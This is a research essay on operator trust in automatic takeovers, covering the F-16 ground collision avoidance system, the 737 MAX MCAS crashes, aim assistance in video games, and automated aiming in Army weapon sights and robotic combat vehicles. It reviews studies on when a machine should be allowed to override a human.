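Engineers began work on the system in 1984, but the Air Force did not put it into service until 2014. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2011), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, trace part of the delay to technology and money. The first version relied on a radar altimeter and worked only in a limited range of flight conditions. The digital map came in the early 1990s. Air Force funding ran out in 1996, and the team looked abroad and partnered with Sweden.

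The system's prospects improved in 2003, when the US Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes how Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the accident data that year. An earlier study had counted accidents but not hours flown, so nobody could calculate a rate. Mapes added the hours and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. A later analysis found that the services' many ground-warning systems had not changed the crash rate.

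The system also "met fierce resistance from the pilot community", according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides that the Air Force cleared for release in 2017. Koltai, Ho and colleagues explored the reasons in surveys and interviews with 15 experimental test pilots, reported in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. Fighter pilots learn to be self-reliant and make life-or-death decisions, so a system that takes the controls goes against their training. Some decision makers also believed that good pilots don't crash, and one saying was that such accidents weed out the weak. Some of the test pilots thought the system would help their colleagues but that they wouldn't need it themselves.

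Some of the opposition was based on false information. According to one rumour, the system had failed on an aircraft that crashed, but that aircraft didn't have it. Supporters learned to present the system as an improvement in combat ability as well as safety, because combat equipment often got money first.

Pilots also had a good practical reason to resist. When they fly low, dive at targets and dodge other aircraft, they come close to the ground on purpose. A system that treated these manoeuvres as accidents would ruin an attack or pull the aircraft up into an enemy's view. Earlier warning systems had produced so many false alarms that pilots turned them off.

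### Waiting until a pilot would already have acted

The engineers ranked three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last, although it is the system's purpose. The ranking makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. Suppose a version that intervenes early would prevent 98 percent of crashes if left on, but annoys half of all pilots into disabling it. If those pilots are as likely to crash as the rest, it will prevent 49 percent. A version that waits longer and prevents 90 percent will save far more people if everyone leaves it on.

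To find out what counted as interference, engineers had test pilots fly toward terrain in various conditions and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped the engineers identify pull-ups that came earlier or later than intended. The engineers defined a nuisance by time rather than by height above the ground, as earlier efforts had, because a pilot in level flight at 100 metres may be safe while one in a steep dive at 1,000 metres may be seconds from death. They found that pilots would not consider an automatic pull-up a nuisance if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up could still clear the ground.

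Given this number, a simple warning would not work either. A pilot who is aware of the situation needs at least two seconds to consistently begin a proper recovery, so a warning that left enough time to respond would annoy pilots by coming at least half a second too early by their own standard. Niedober and colleagues conclude that a nuisance-free system has to perform the recovery itself.

Waiting until the last moment also settles most disagreements over who is right. The delay works as a test of the pilot's condition, since someone who hasn't pulled up by then has almost certainly not chosen to hit the ground. As an invented example, suppose pilots make 1,000 dives. In 999 of them, the pilot pulls up between two and five seconds before the last possible moment, and in one the pilot is unconscious. A system that acts five seconds before that moment would take control 1,000 times and be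 needed once. One that acts at 1.5 seconds would take control only in the dive where the pilot is unconscious.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the pull-up, in which the aircraft rolls level and pulls 5 g, matches pilots' training, and that this familiarity strengthened test pilots' trust. The manoeuvre has to be forceful because a gentler one would need to start earlier and would become a nuisance.

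Pilots keep the last word, at least formally, because they can turn the system off and, according to Lockheed Martin, override it. An unconscious pilot can't do either, but a disoriented pilot can, and may be convinced that the aircraft is climbing when it is diving. For that pilot, the automatic pull-up is a judgement conflict in the full sense, and the right to override it is dangerous. Selective override works when operators can tell good corrections from bad ones, but it fails when the pilot's own senses are the source of the error.

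### What pilots said after flying with it

Airman Magazine recounts one rescue. A student pilot blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g, and the aircraft fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet. The instructor, Luke O'Sullivan, watched from another F-16 and radioed "Two recover." With less than four seconds left, the student's aircraft rolled upright and climbed. O'Sullivan did not know whether the student or the computer had recovered the aircraft until they watched the cockpit recording after the mission.

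Most pilots will never need the system to rescue them, so their acceptance depends on what it does the rest of the time. The test pilots told Lyons and colleagues that they trusted it mainly because it gave no false alarms. They also mentioned its record in tests, its use of a familiar manoeuvre, and a display of two arrowheads that move toward each other and meet as the pull-up begins.

Koltai and colleagues asked the test pilots to choose the highest level of automation they would accept for this task on a ten-level scale. Most often they chose level seven, at which the computer does the whole job and then always tells the human what it did. Niedober and colleagues report that 65 percent of the pilots chose this level, compared with 80 percent of the 15 engineers they surveyed. Eleven test pilots also marked how their trust had changed relative to the system's capability. They tended to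 trust the system too little at first, and by the end their trust nearly matched its capability but was still slightly too low.

These pilots had reasons to view the system favourably. All had flown with it, their median experience working on it was two and a half years, and they knew and respected its engineers. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the results too positive. Pilots without that history might react differently.

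The pilots disagreed about the arrowheads, which give a pilot the chance to pull up before the computer does but also show how close the aircraft can get to the ground before the computer takes over. Test pilots who worked on development tended to want the arrowheads off by default, while those who tested aircraft for operational use tended to want them on. Three of the 15 pilots said that having the system would change the way they flew, and one admitted to flying lower more comfortably with it. If many pilots did this, they would lose some of the safety the system provides. The system could also activate more often, since its timing is based on pilots flying as they did before.

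Researchers then studied the system in operational squadrons, in what Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes as a four-year project. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the first year of interviews with F-16 pilots. The pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. Reports of lives saved influenced their trust, and they attributed faults to hardware problems. They also said that an activation did not harm a pilot's reputation, which the researchers had not expected. Some in the profession believed that good pilots don't crash, so shame could have been a strong reason to switch the system off. The interviews again suggested that the arrowheads on the display could change how pilots flew, so that concern remained.

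For *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019), Richardson, Truong and Choi surveyed 142 active-duty F-16 pilots and fitted a technology acceptance model, which proposes that people use a tool when they find it useful, and find it more useful when it is easy to use. Ease of use was moderately related to perceived usefulness, which was strongly related to use.

The result is consistent with the interviews, but it does little to explain why pilots tolerate losing control. Auto GCAS runs in the background and needs no action from the pilot, so using it largely means not switching it off. Because the survey was taken at one time, it also can't show whether pilots keep the system on because they find it useful or come to regard it as useful because it is always on.

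The Air Force had expected the system to save 10 lives and more than 14 aircraft over the remaining service life of the F-16. In December 2026, Lockheed Martin's head in Israel, Tal Galaor, said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s so far, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The company's own page gives the same numbers next to text from about 2019, so the count may be out of date. It also doesn't show how often the system has pulled up unnecessarily or how many pilots have flown with it off.

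Governments and armed forces now want the system. Israel is buying it for its F-16s. 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026) reports that after one of Taiwan's F-16s crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan's military wrote to the US Air Force's chief of staff to ask for faster installation. The US Navy plans to install it on two more types of jet, according to Aviation Week. These decisions show that institutions trust the system, but the interviews are better evidence of what pilots think.

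### The Boeing 737 MAX

A different kind of automatic takeover contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The plane had a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor reading was wrong, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down as the pilots tried to raise it.

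The Lion Air crew countered MCAS more than 20 times. When a pilot pressed the switch that raises the nose, MCAS stopped, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot let go. MCAS moved the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface at the tail, while pulling on the control column moves only the smaller elevator behind it. MCAS kept shifting the position where the controls came to rest, so the pilots had to pull harder and harder to stay level. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but Boeing had disabled that safeguard for MCAS.

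In principle, the pilots still had the last word, because two cockpit switches cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. A crew flying the same Lion Air aircraft the day before had used them and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and a crew had to work out what was happening amid several misleading warnings. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser with the hand wheel. They apparently turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

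MCAS and Auto GCAS both moved an aircraft without a pilot's command, so the takeover alone doesn't explain why MCAS killed people while Auto GCAS saved pilots. MCAS acted on one faulty sensor, long before any real emergency, and started again each time the pilots corrected it. Its mistakes also pushed the aircraft toward the ground, whereas a mistaken pull-up from Auto GCAS usually just interrupts a manoeuvre for a few seconds. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors, to act only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and never to push harder than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column.

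### When a machine should be able to take over

The usual advice is to leave the last word with the operator. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) includes "defer to people" among 14 rules for designers, which were based on a review of 120 articles and revised after feedback from practitioners. The steering experiment and the 737 MAX both support the rule. The drivers could see obstacles the machine could not, and the airline pilots knew from the view and the other instruments that something was wrong with the commands. A machine with no information about an obstacle, or with a false reading, can't detect its own mistake, so only someone outside it can stop it.

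However, the advice assumes that the operator can judge and act. If a pilot is unconscious, or needs two seconds to respond when only one and a half remain, deferring to the pilot means letting the aircraft crash. A strict rule of human authority doesn't protect the pilot's judgement in these cases, because the pilot either can't judge at all or can't act in time.

The F-16's ground collision system suggests some conditions for letting a machine take control from its operator. The machine should have good evidence of danger, wait until a capable operator would already have acted, make a correction that does little harm if it is mistaken, and then return control. The operator should know the system exists and be able to cancel it quickly. Even under these conditions, a disoriented pilot will sometimes cancel a correct pull-up and crash. Removing the ability to cancel would save that pilot,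 but it would leave others unable to stop the system when it acts on a bad map or a failed sensor. The system's record makes keeping that ability seem a reasonable tradeoff, though nobody has compared results with and without it.

Aiming rarely meets these conditions. No pilot wants to hit the ground, so a late pull-up is strong evidence that something has gone wrong. A marksman who hasn't fired may be slow or may have decided to wait, and a machine can't distinguish the two from the delay alone. A pilot can also try again after an unnecessary pull-up, but a shot at the wrong person can't be undone. The case for a brief takeover is therefore better when a sight holds fire than when it picks a target or shoots, though even holding fire could be fatal to a soldier under attack.

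## Skilled and unskilled players given aim assistance in games

A wrong shot in a video game loses the player a few points, so researchers can test what happens when a program pulls a player's aim to the wrong target. Many people who play shooters, in which the player sees through a character's eyes and aims a crosshair, have practised this kind of aiming for years. The game can record every movement and shot, and researchers can change the aim assistance from round to round or hide it from the player. *Esports and expertise* (2025) says that the usual laboratory task, pointing and clicking, often does not reproduce the recoil and spread of weapons in competitive shooters.

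The players in these studies were volunteers, and many of the "experts" had only called themselves that. In matches between strong and weak players, aim assistance went to whoever was behind, so much of the evidence on strong players comes from people who played against aim assistance rather than used it.

### How games make a target easier to hit

Most aim assistance changes one of the quantities in Fitts's law, which predicts how long a person takes to point at something:

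time = a + b × log₂(D/W + 1)

D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants that researchers measure for each pointing device. If a target is 700 pixels away and 100 pixels wide, the logarithm is log₂(8) = 3. Doubling the width or halving the distance lowers it to log₂(4.5), or about 2.17. If b were 0.2 seconds, either change would save about 0.17 seconds.

One form of aim assistance, the area cursor, effectively widens targets by enlarging the area a shot can hit. An ordinary shot hits only what lies on a single line, but with an area cursor the program checks a box around that line. If the box contains several enemies, Vicencio-Moreira's version selects the one closest to the centre of the crosshair.

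That version had ten levels of help, and the main comparisons between techniques used level 8. At that level, sticky targets divided the mouse's movement by 12 while the crosshair was over an enemy, so crossing an enemy 50 pixels wide took as much hand movement as crossing 600 pixels of empty space. This makes it easier to stop on a stationary enemy but harder to follow one who runs. Games such as Call of Duty tend to move the crosshair along with the enemy, but Vicencio-Moreira's version did not.

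When several enemies are in view, target gravity pulls the crosshair toward a weighted average of their positions. An enemy's weight falls with the square of their distance from the player, so an enemy 10 metres away gets four times the weight of one 20 metres away. With those two in view, the program pulls the crosshair toward a spot a fifth of the way from the nearer enemy to the farther one, where nobody is standing. The weights also don't depend on which enemy the player wants to shoot. The program pulls only while the mouse is already moving toward that spot, but a player moving the crosshair to the farther enemy could easily be doing that.

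Bullet magnetism bends the shot towards an enemy without moving the crosshair. At level 8, a shot that would have passed within about 72 centimetres of an enemy's centre still hit. Target lock turns the player's view automatically and cuts the remaining distance between the crosshair and the enemy almost to zero.

Some games adapt aim assistance to the situation. Game Developer, a trade site, describes assistance that predicts where a moving enemy will be. A project page at Worcester Polytechnic Institute suggests increasing aim assistance in proportion to a player's network delay.

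### From a target range to a realistic shooter

In *Target Assistance for Subtly Balancing Competitive Play* (2011), Bateman, Mandryk and colleagues had people of different skill levels compete in a shooting-gallery game. Of the three techniques they compared, enlarged hit areas and target gravity significantly narrowed the gap between the players' scores. The game was two-dimensional, and its targets were all equally worth hitting, so a pull toward the wrong one did little harm.

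Vicencio-Moreira, Mandryk and colleagues (2014), in *The Effectiveness (or Lack Thereof) of Aim-Assist Techniques*, then tested all five techniques in 3D environments. In their first study, 12 people shot at stationary targets on a range. In the second, 16 people, half of them experts, played through a map with 12 armed enemies and 8 friendly turtles, which the researchers had asked them not to shoot. In the third, 15 people played two versions of a shorter map, one without turtles and one with a sniper rifle in place of the assault rifle. Everyone aimed with a mouse and knew that some rounds would include aim assistance.

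The table lists the measures on which each technique did significantly better than no help, at level 8:

| Technique | Target range | Full map | Map without turtles | Map with sniper rifle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target lock | hits, headshots, kills | hits, headshots, time, deaths | not tested | not tested |
| Bullet magnetism | hits, headshots, kills | headshots, deaths | hits, headshots, time, deaths | headshots, time |
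| Enlarged hit area | hits, kills | none | hits | hits, time |
| Sticky targets | hits | none | none | none |
| Target gravity | none | none | headshots | none |

Target lock was the only technique that helped on every objective measure in the full map, and players noticed it more than most of the other techniques. The researchers dropped it from the third study because it was so obvious and players associate it with cheating programs. Players noticed bullet magnetism less, although the thesis is inconsistent about whether they noticed it with the sniper rifle.

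Vicencio-Moreira attributes the results to when each technique acts. Bullet magnetism and enlarged hit areas change the shot after the player has finished aiming, whereas gravity and sticky targets change how the crosshair moves while the player is still aiming. Players who had planned to shoot targets in a certain order sometimes had to work against the pull. In those cases the assistance conflicted with the player's judgement during real aiming, and the study's participants included experts.

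The researchers set the strength of each technique separately, however, and Vicencio-Moreira warns that the results can't show which is best. Sticky targets slowed the mouse twelvefold, and a milder version might have done better. The results may also differ for console players, who aim with thumbsticks.

The studies did not consistently find that experts benefited less than novices from aim assistance, although they should have, since they have less error to correct. With the sniper rifle, experts finished faster than novices when they had bullet magnetism or an enlarged hit area, which may mean they made better use of the help. But each study included only four to eight experts, so it could easily have missed a difference in either direction.

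### Matches between strong and weak players

Vicencio-Moreira next used the help to even out one-on-one matches. The level of help equalled the number of kills a player trailed by. In the first attempt, ten novices each played an expert. Accuracy improved with the enlarged hit area, but the gap in scores barely changed. Novices got lost on the map, while experts learned where to find health packs and returned to each fight fully healed. By the time the program gave much help, a novice was often too far behind to catch up.

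A second experiment, also published in 2015, as *Now You Can Compete With Anyone*, used much stronger help. With bullet magnetism, a player who was one kill behind could miss an enemy's centre by 96 centimetres and still hit, and one who was ten behind could miss by about two metres. An extended version kept the weakest level on for 30 seconds after the scores became equal. A combined version also showed both players where their opponent was and changed how much damage each shot did. At the highest level, the weaker player could kill with two body shots and survive 50.

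Fifteen pairs played one five-minute round with each version and one without help:

| | No help | Enlarged hit area | Bullet magnetism | Extended version | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds won by the weaker player | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Average changes of lead | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Weaker players who called the round fair | 8 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Stronger players who called the round fair | 11 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 10 |

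The stronger player still usually won. Both players enjoyed the extended and combined versions more than the round without help, even though experts facing novices noticed that their opponents were getting help in the combined version. Vicencio-Moreira thinks they enjoyed the suspense of a closer match, and cites an experiment in which 69 percent of people chose to replay a game they had won narrowly rather than one they had won easily.

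Vicencio-Moreira also concludes that the help did not make the matches seem less fair to the stronger players. The data don't establish this, because each statistical test checked only whether the answers differed from an even split between "fair" and "unfair". None compared a round with help to the round without it. The drop from 11 stronger players to 8 in the extended version could be chance, or it could be a real loss of perceived fairness that 15 people were too few to confirm.

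The players received ten dollars for a session of about 45 minutes and had little at stake. Vicencio-Moreira acknowledges that strong players who take pride in their ability might come to resent the help. A tournament or public ranking would give them more reason to resent it.

*Towards handicapping for online competitive video games* (2025) reviews studies that gave one player an advantage or the other a handicap, and concludes that this is likely to make games more enjoyable, especially for weaker players.

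### Telling players about the help

Players in the matches knew that a round might include help, but not which rounds did. Game designers often prefer to hide such help. Vicencio-Moreira cites earlier research suggesting that assisted players may credit the system for their success and feel their achievements are meaningless.

Bateman and colleagues told players about the aim assistance after they had played. The less skilled players had reported more fun when the assistance made them competitive, and even after learning about it, they thought this kind of balancing was good for group play. But these players had just benefited from the assistance, and they were judging it for group play, so they may still have thought less of their own scores.

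*Assistance in Games*, a student dissertation (Lusty, 2026), compared visible and hidden help in a platform game, in which the player runs and jumps between ledges. It concluded that hidden help could make a game more responsive without reducing players' sense of achievement, while visible help needed to be optional and suited to the situation. The first finding is unsurprising, since players who don't know they were helped have no reason to discount their achievement.

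Visible help can also fail because players don't understand it. *Aiming with Assistance*, a thesis from Queen's University in Canada that included a test with 18 pairs of adults, found that players need to know what the visual effects are for before they can use them. Players generally viewed the help positively in social games, but it narrowed the score gap only when a game was very one-sided.

Experts may respond to disclosure differently from novices. In *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025), the effect of telling players that a game's AI was superhuman on their trust and perceived fairness depended on their expertise and the context. The study wasn't about aim assistance, but it suggests that the views of Bateman and colleagues' weaker players are a poor guide to how experts would react.

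*What Can I Do for You* (2026) tested AI companions that help people play virtual reality games. Players rated the experience higher when they controlled the companion or discussed the game with it than when it played for them. The researchers attribute this to differences in initiative and control as well as the amount of help. This fits the earlier finding that the feeling of control seems to depend more on what a program takes over than on how much it helps.

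### Confusion over who acted

Hidden aim assistance makes it hard for players to know whether they would have hit a target on their own. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Cimolino and Graham, 2022), a survey of 55 shared control systems, includes the game Gekku Aim. When the player shoots, the game's program overrides their aim at the last moment and points directly at the closest opponent.

Cimolino and Graham warn that when a person and a machine share control smoothly, it can be unclear which of them is acting. They describe a device that stimulates a person's forearm muscles so that the hand catches a falling ruler with superhuman timing. If the device reacted before the person noticed the ruler falling, they might not feel in control. Its designers therefore delayed the stimulation so that the catch felt like the person's own but was still faster than normal. Designers can evidently change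 how much people feel an action is their own even when the machine still produces it.

Something similar may have happened in the matches. Weaker players felt more competent with bullet magnetism and with the combined version than with no help, and players generally rated the help they received at only 2 to 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. Vicencio-Moreira infers that weaker players credited their better results to their own improvement. Ratings of autonomy, meaning a person's sense of choice and agency, did not change detectably for either the weaker or the stronger player. Bullet magnetism does not change the aiming movement, so it gave players little reason to feel that someone else was aiming.

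### Effects on learning

Players who take credit for what aim assistance does may also stop improving. In research on how people learn movements, the guidance hypothesis holds that people who practise with constant guidance come to depend on it. Vicencio-Moreira cites a similar worry that enlarged hit areas may encourage sloppy aiming in players who get used to them.

Gutwin, Vicencio-Moreira and Mandryk (*Does Helping Hurt?*, 2016) compared shooter players who had aim assistance with players who did not. According to a review by Kostic, Kisic and colleagues (*Aim Assistance in Video Games*, 2026), the assistance improved players' performance and made them feel more competent. After the researchers removed it, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they had improved.

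Kostic and colleagues go too far in concluding that aim assistance does not hinder aiming skill. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the groups learned equally well, and a small loss could build up over months of play. The comparison also concerns how much people gain from practice. An expert might have the opposite problem, because years of practice suit one way of moving the crosshair and the assistance changes how it moves.

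### Why a strong player might object

A skilled player who dislikes aim assistance may feel that it disturbs practised movements, reduces their credit for success, or is unfair to opponents. The studies can only partly separate these complaints.

The tests against computer-controlled enemies provide the best evidence on movement. Players struggled with a crosshair that moved or slowed by itself even though there were no human opponents to treat unfairly, which suggests that the help disturbed their aiming. If practice made the problem worse, experts should have struggled more than novices, but the studies did not detect that. The evidence for a special problem among experts is largely anecdotal. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *handicapping competitive games*, writes that good players learn split-second reactions to a game's fixed values, such as the damage a shot does, and that handicaps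 which change those values upset their instincts.

Fairness is easier to study in the matches, because the program rarely changed the stronger players' aim or gave them hits they hadn't earned. But four of the 15 called the round unfair even when nobody had help, presumably because the players were so unevenly matched. A player who answered "no" to the fairness question could therefore have been objecting to the help or to the mismatch.

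Comparing aim assistance with a score handicap could separate these reasons further. *Towards Handicapping for Online Competitive Video Games* distinguishes hidden aim assistance, which changes the game for the weaker player, from a score handicap, which lets both play normally. An expert who would happily give an opponent a five-kill head start but objects to the opponent's aim assistance isn't objecting to unequal treatment itself.

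Credit is the hardest of the three to isolate. Researchers could give experts bullet magnetism against computer-controlled enemies and tell only half of the experts about it. Bullet magnetism would not interfere with their control of the crosshair, and no human opponent would be at a disadvantage, so if the informed half liked playing with it less, credit would be a likely reason.

A player who wants undisturbed movements might accept help that acts after the shot, while one who wants credit might prefer a cue. *External Assistance Techniques That Target Core Game Tasks for Balancing Game Difficulty* (2020) lists 27 ways to help a player perform a task without changing the task, such as a signal that shows when to jump. In tests with two games, such help improved performance and made the games less challenging. A strong player might still turn down a useful correction or cue, much as the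 national security forecasters gave too little weight to an algorithm's advice.

### Where errors cost lives

The finding most relevant to weapon sights is that the performance of aim assistance depended heavily on the setting. Techniques that worked on a target range often stopped working once enemies moved and shot back and non-target turtles got in the way. A weapon sight that does well against single targets on a range could likewise fail when soldiers and civilians are close together.

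For such a sight, the most important result would be how often people shot the wrong target. The 2014 studies put friendly turtles on the map to test this kind of confusion, but the measures Vicencio-Moreira lists are hits, headshots, time, deaths and players' ratings, not the number of turtles shot. A technique could reduce the player's deaths and still cause more friendly fire.

The success of bullet magnetism is less relevant to rifle sights, because a sight can't bend an ordinary bullet after it leaves the barrel. Correcting a shot after the person has finished aiming also leaves them no chance to object. This matters less in a game, where the player can shoot again.

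Strong players' tolerance of help for their opponents is even less likely to carry over to work outside games. They seem to have enjoyed the suspense of a closer contest, but soldiers and surgeons don't want suspense in their work. Hiding the help is also hard to defend outside games, because people who don't know about a system can't recognise when it fails, as happened to the first 737 MAX crews, who hadn't been told about MCAS.

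Researchers could use games to collect evidence that would be dangerous to collect elsewhere. A program could record which enemy the aim assistance pulled toward, which one the player shot, and which one the player had earlier said they wanted to shoot. With enough skilled players, researchers could then measure how often experts resist a wrong correction and how often they resist a right one.

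## Soldiers using computed aim points

When a sight marks its computed aim point, a soldier who distrusts the mark can aim elsewhere, and nobody learns of the disagreement unless something records both the mark and the aim. Other systems withhold the shot until the aim is good enough. A soldier who disagrees with such a system can't fire unless it allows an override, perhaps while an enemy is shooting back. The available research on soldiers consists mostly of equipment trials, questionnaires about trust and simulated decisions about whether to attack, and it doesn't closely examine either kind of disagreement.

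### The Army's M157 sight

In March 2024 the US Army began issuing the M157, a sight for its new M7 rifle and M250 automatic rifle. The sight measures the distance to a target, calculates the bullet's trajectory and displays information over the soldier's view. According to *Next Generation Squad Weapons (NGSW) Weapons and Ammunition (W&A)*, a 2024 assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), soldiers rated the sight's usability "below average/failing", and an M7 fitted with it had a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure.

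The programme's managers made technical changes, and the Army tested the weapons again in October 2024. DOT&E's 2025 report of the same name found that ergonomic complaints about the sight "persisted". Most M250s fitted with the sight did not hold their zero, the alignment between where the sight points and where the bullets land. Soldiers also complained about gas from the weapons and extreme heat from the suppressors.

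None of this shows that soldiers rejected the computed corrections. A usability rating can reflect awkward controls, breakdowns or the way the sight sits on the rifle. Weight may also have mattered, though neither report mentions it. A soldier could dislike the buttons and still use the computed aim point. The published summaries don't separate these complaints, and the full assessment behind the 2024 rating is classified.

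The 2025 report also states that soldiers consistently qualified with the new weapons and showed that they could engage targets at extended distances. Some of them presumably used the computed aim point, but the report doesn't give their results with and without it.

The lost zero makes soldiers' reactions even harder to interpret. If a sight shifts by a tenth of a degree, the shot lands about half a metre off at 300 metres, however good the calculation. A soldier would then be right to stop trusting the computed aim point, but switching to the ordinary crosshair might not help, because if the whole sight has moved, the crosshair is off by the same amount. The soldier sees only a miss, which could equally come from a bad calculation or a poor trigger squeeze.

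Levesque, Banko and Binsch's earlier study, *Professional Soldier Assessment of a Rifle-mounted Target Hand-off System* (2015), avoided the hardware problems by having Canadian infantrymen fight 64 simulated missions at desktop computers. In half of them, the eight soldiers on one side could mark a location so that it appeared in their teammates' sights. The marks were always exact, but they showed where something was rather than where to aim.

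The soldiers rated the system favourably, but Levesque and colleagues detected no benefit in combat. In the attack missions where the enemy shot accurately, the section took 15 casualties in eight missions without the system and 17 in eight with it. Eight soldiers are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Because the marks appeared automatically in everyone's sight, the researchers could measure how often soldiers sent them but not how much anyone acted on them.

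### How precise the aim must be before release

A system that withholds the shot needs a rule for how close the aim has to be. A small permitted area around the aim point makes the shots fired more accurate, but the soldier waits longer for them. Halving the width of the area cuts it to a quarter of its size, so an unsteady aim crosses it less often. With a large area, the soldier hardly notices the system and gets little benefit from it.

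*Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems*, a 2022 set of slides by Tweedell, outlines a plan at the Army Research Laboratory to study this tradeoff. Researchers would systematically vary the area that permits release, for different kinds of engagement and different amounts of time, and predict the effect on performance. Tweedell justifies the work by noting that human error still makes up a large part of total marksmanship error. The laboratory does not appear to have published any results.

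Even if it had, the planned measures would have covered hits, not whether soldiers would want the system on. A small area setting might score best on a firing range but frustrate soldiers so much that they switch the system off, as pilots did with ground warnings that gave too many false alarms.

The slides also describe wind as a large unknown. At the time, no automated method corrected the aim point for it, so soldiers did so by hand or by intuition. This is a particular problem for a system that withholds shots. The expert in the earlier example aims 20 centimetres to the left because the wind will push the bullet that far to the right. If the system ignores wind and permits release only within 10 centimetres of the centre, it will block that shot. The best the expert can do is aim 10 centimetres to the left and hit 10 centimetres to the right. Widening the limit to 25 centimetres would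 let the expert fire as intended, but would help an unsteady novice much less than the narrower limit. If the system only displayed a mark that ignored wind, the expert could aim to one side of it.

Tweedell also warns that software for recognising targets can fail when an adversary changes appearance or tactics. If a weapon could fire only when the software recognised a target, a soldier could be unable to shoot a real enemy in view.

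### Crews of armed robotic vehicles

The Army has studied trust more thoroughly in crews that operate an armed robotic vehicle from inside another vehicle. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, followed a platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado. Four crews each completed seven live-fire engagements and needed 70 out of 100 points to qualify in each. They qualified in 23 of the 28, and the least experienced crew had four of the five failures.

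The crews scored well but had little trust in the equipment. On a seven-point scale, the soldiers who operated the vehicle rated the equipment's trustworthiness 1.57 on average, and the gunners rated it 3.50. Even after substantial training, crews chose to do many tasks by hand. In debriefings they raised concerns about safety and reliability. The vehicle's speed was also limited in autonomous mode, which was itself a reason to drive manually. Because the crews did so much themselves, their good scores do not show that they accepted the automation or that it worked well.

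The gunners also rated the automated driving poorly, although they hadn't used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced them. If distrust spreads within a crew this way, soldiers could come to distrust a sight they have never fired with.

Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming: Team Trust Metrics*, asked specifically about the gun. Their final data came from 24 West Point cadets, who worked in pairs on a simulated robotic vehicle after five minutes of training, one driving and the other handling the gun. The system could help find targets and keep the gun on them, while the gunner made fine adjustments for wind and terrain and decided when to fire. The gunner therefore corrected the machine's aim, the reverse of the usual aiming correction.

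Trust in the gun's automation averaged 4.42 out of 7 among gunners and 4.63 among drivers. The cadets' other ratings of readiness, confidence and trust averaged between 5.3 and 5.8. In the second of two exercises, crews that hit their targets sooner tended to trust the gun's automation more, with a correlation of −0.627 between hit time and trust. The report calls this significant but gives a p-value of 0.060, just above the usual threshold. A correlation of that size across 12 crews should give a p-value of about 0.03, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

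Schaefer and colleagues interpret the correlation to mean that crews trust the automation when they can use it effectively. Alternatively, better gunners may have hit sooner through their own skill and given the system some of the credit. The software logged how often operators intervened and how long they relied on the vehicle. Those figures might have helped settle the question, but the published results omit them. Trust ratings are a poor substitute for such records, as the army aviators' use of automation showed.

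### Control without extra work

*Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025), a presentation from the Army's armaments centre, summarises questionnaires that soldiers filled in at exercises and demonstrations in 2023 and 2024. The soldiers wanted to control lethality without that control becoming a burden. Above all, they asked for equipment that was simple and reliable and didn't slow the unit down. One comment was "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me", and the soldiers also wanted emergency stops and a display of the system's status.

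These comments probably came from a questionnaire in which 88 soldiers advised engineers on fully autonomous weapons, though the slides don't identify the source. A soldier who worries about a machine that fires by itself may not mind a sight that needs someone to press the trigger.

The two wishes could still conflict in a sight, because asking soldiers to confirm every correction would give them control but slow them down. A soldier can ignore an aim mark with almost no effort. If the sight instead withholds the shot, the soldier may need no extra effort while agreeing with the system, but overriding it could take time the soldier doesn't have. Mezzacappa lists override functions among the subjects the centre planned to study.

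### Feeling responsible

An AI adviser can change how responsible its user feels even when it doesn't control the weapon. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk to others nearby. They did this without AI, with an aggressive AI adviser, and with a conservative one.

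In the morally difficult cases, the advice influenced the cadets' decisions. The cadets also reported less responsibility when working with either AI, although the decision was still theirs. An implicit measure of agency rose with the moral difficulty of the case, so the rise isn't evidence that the AI strengthened their sense of agency.

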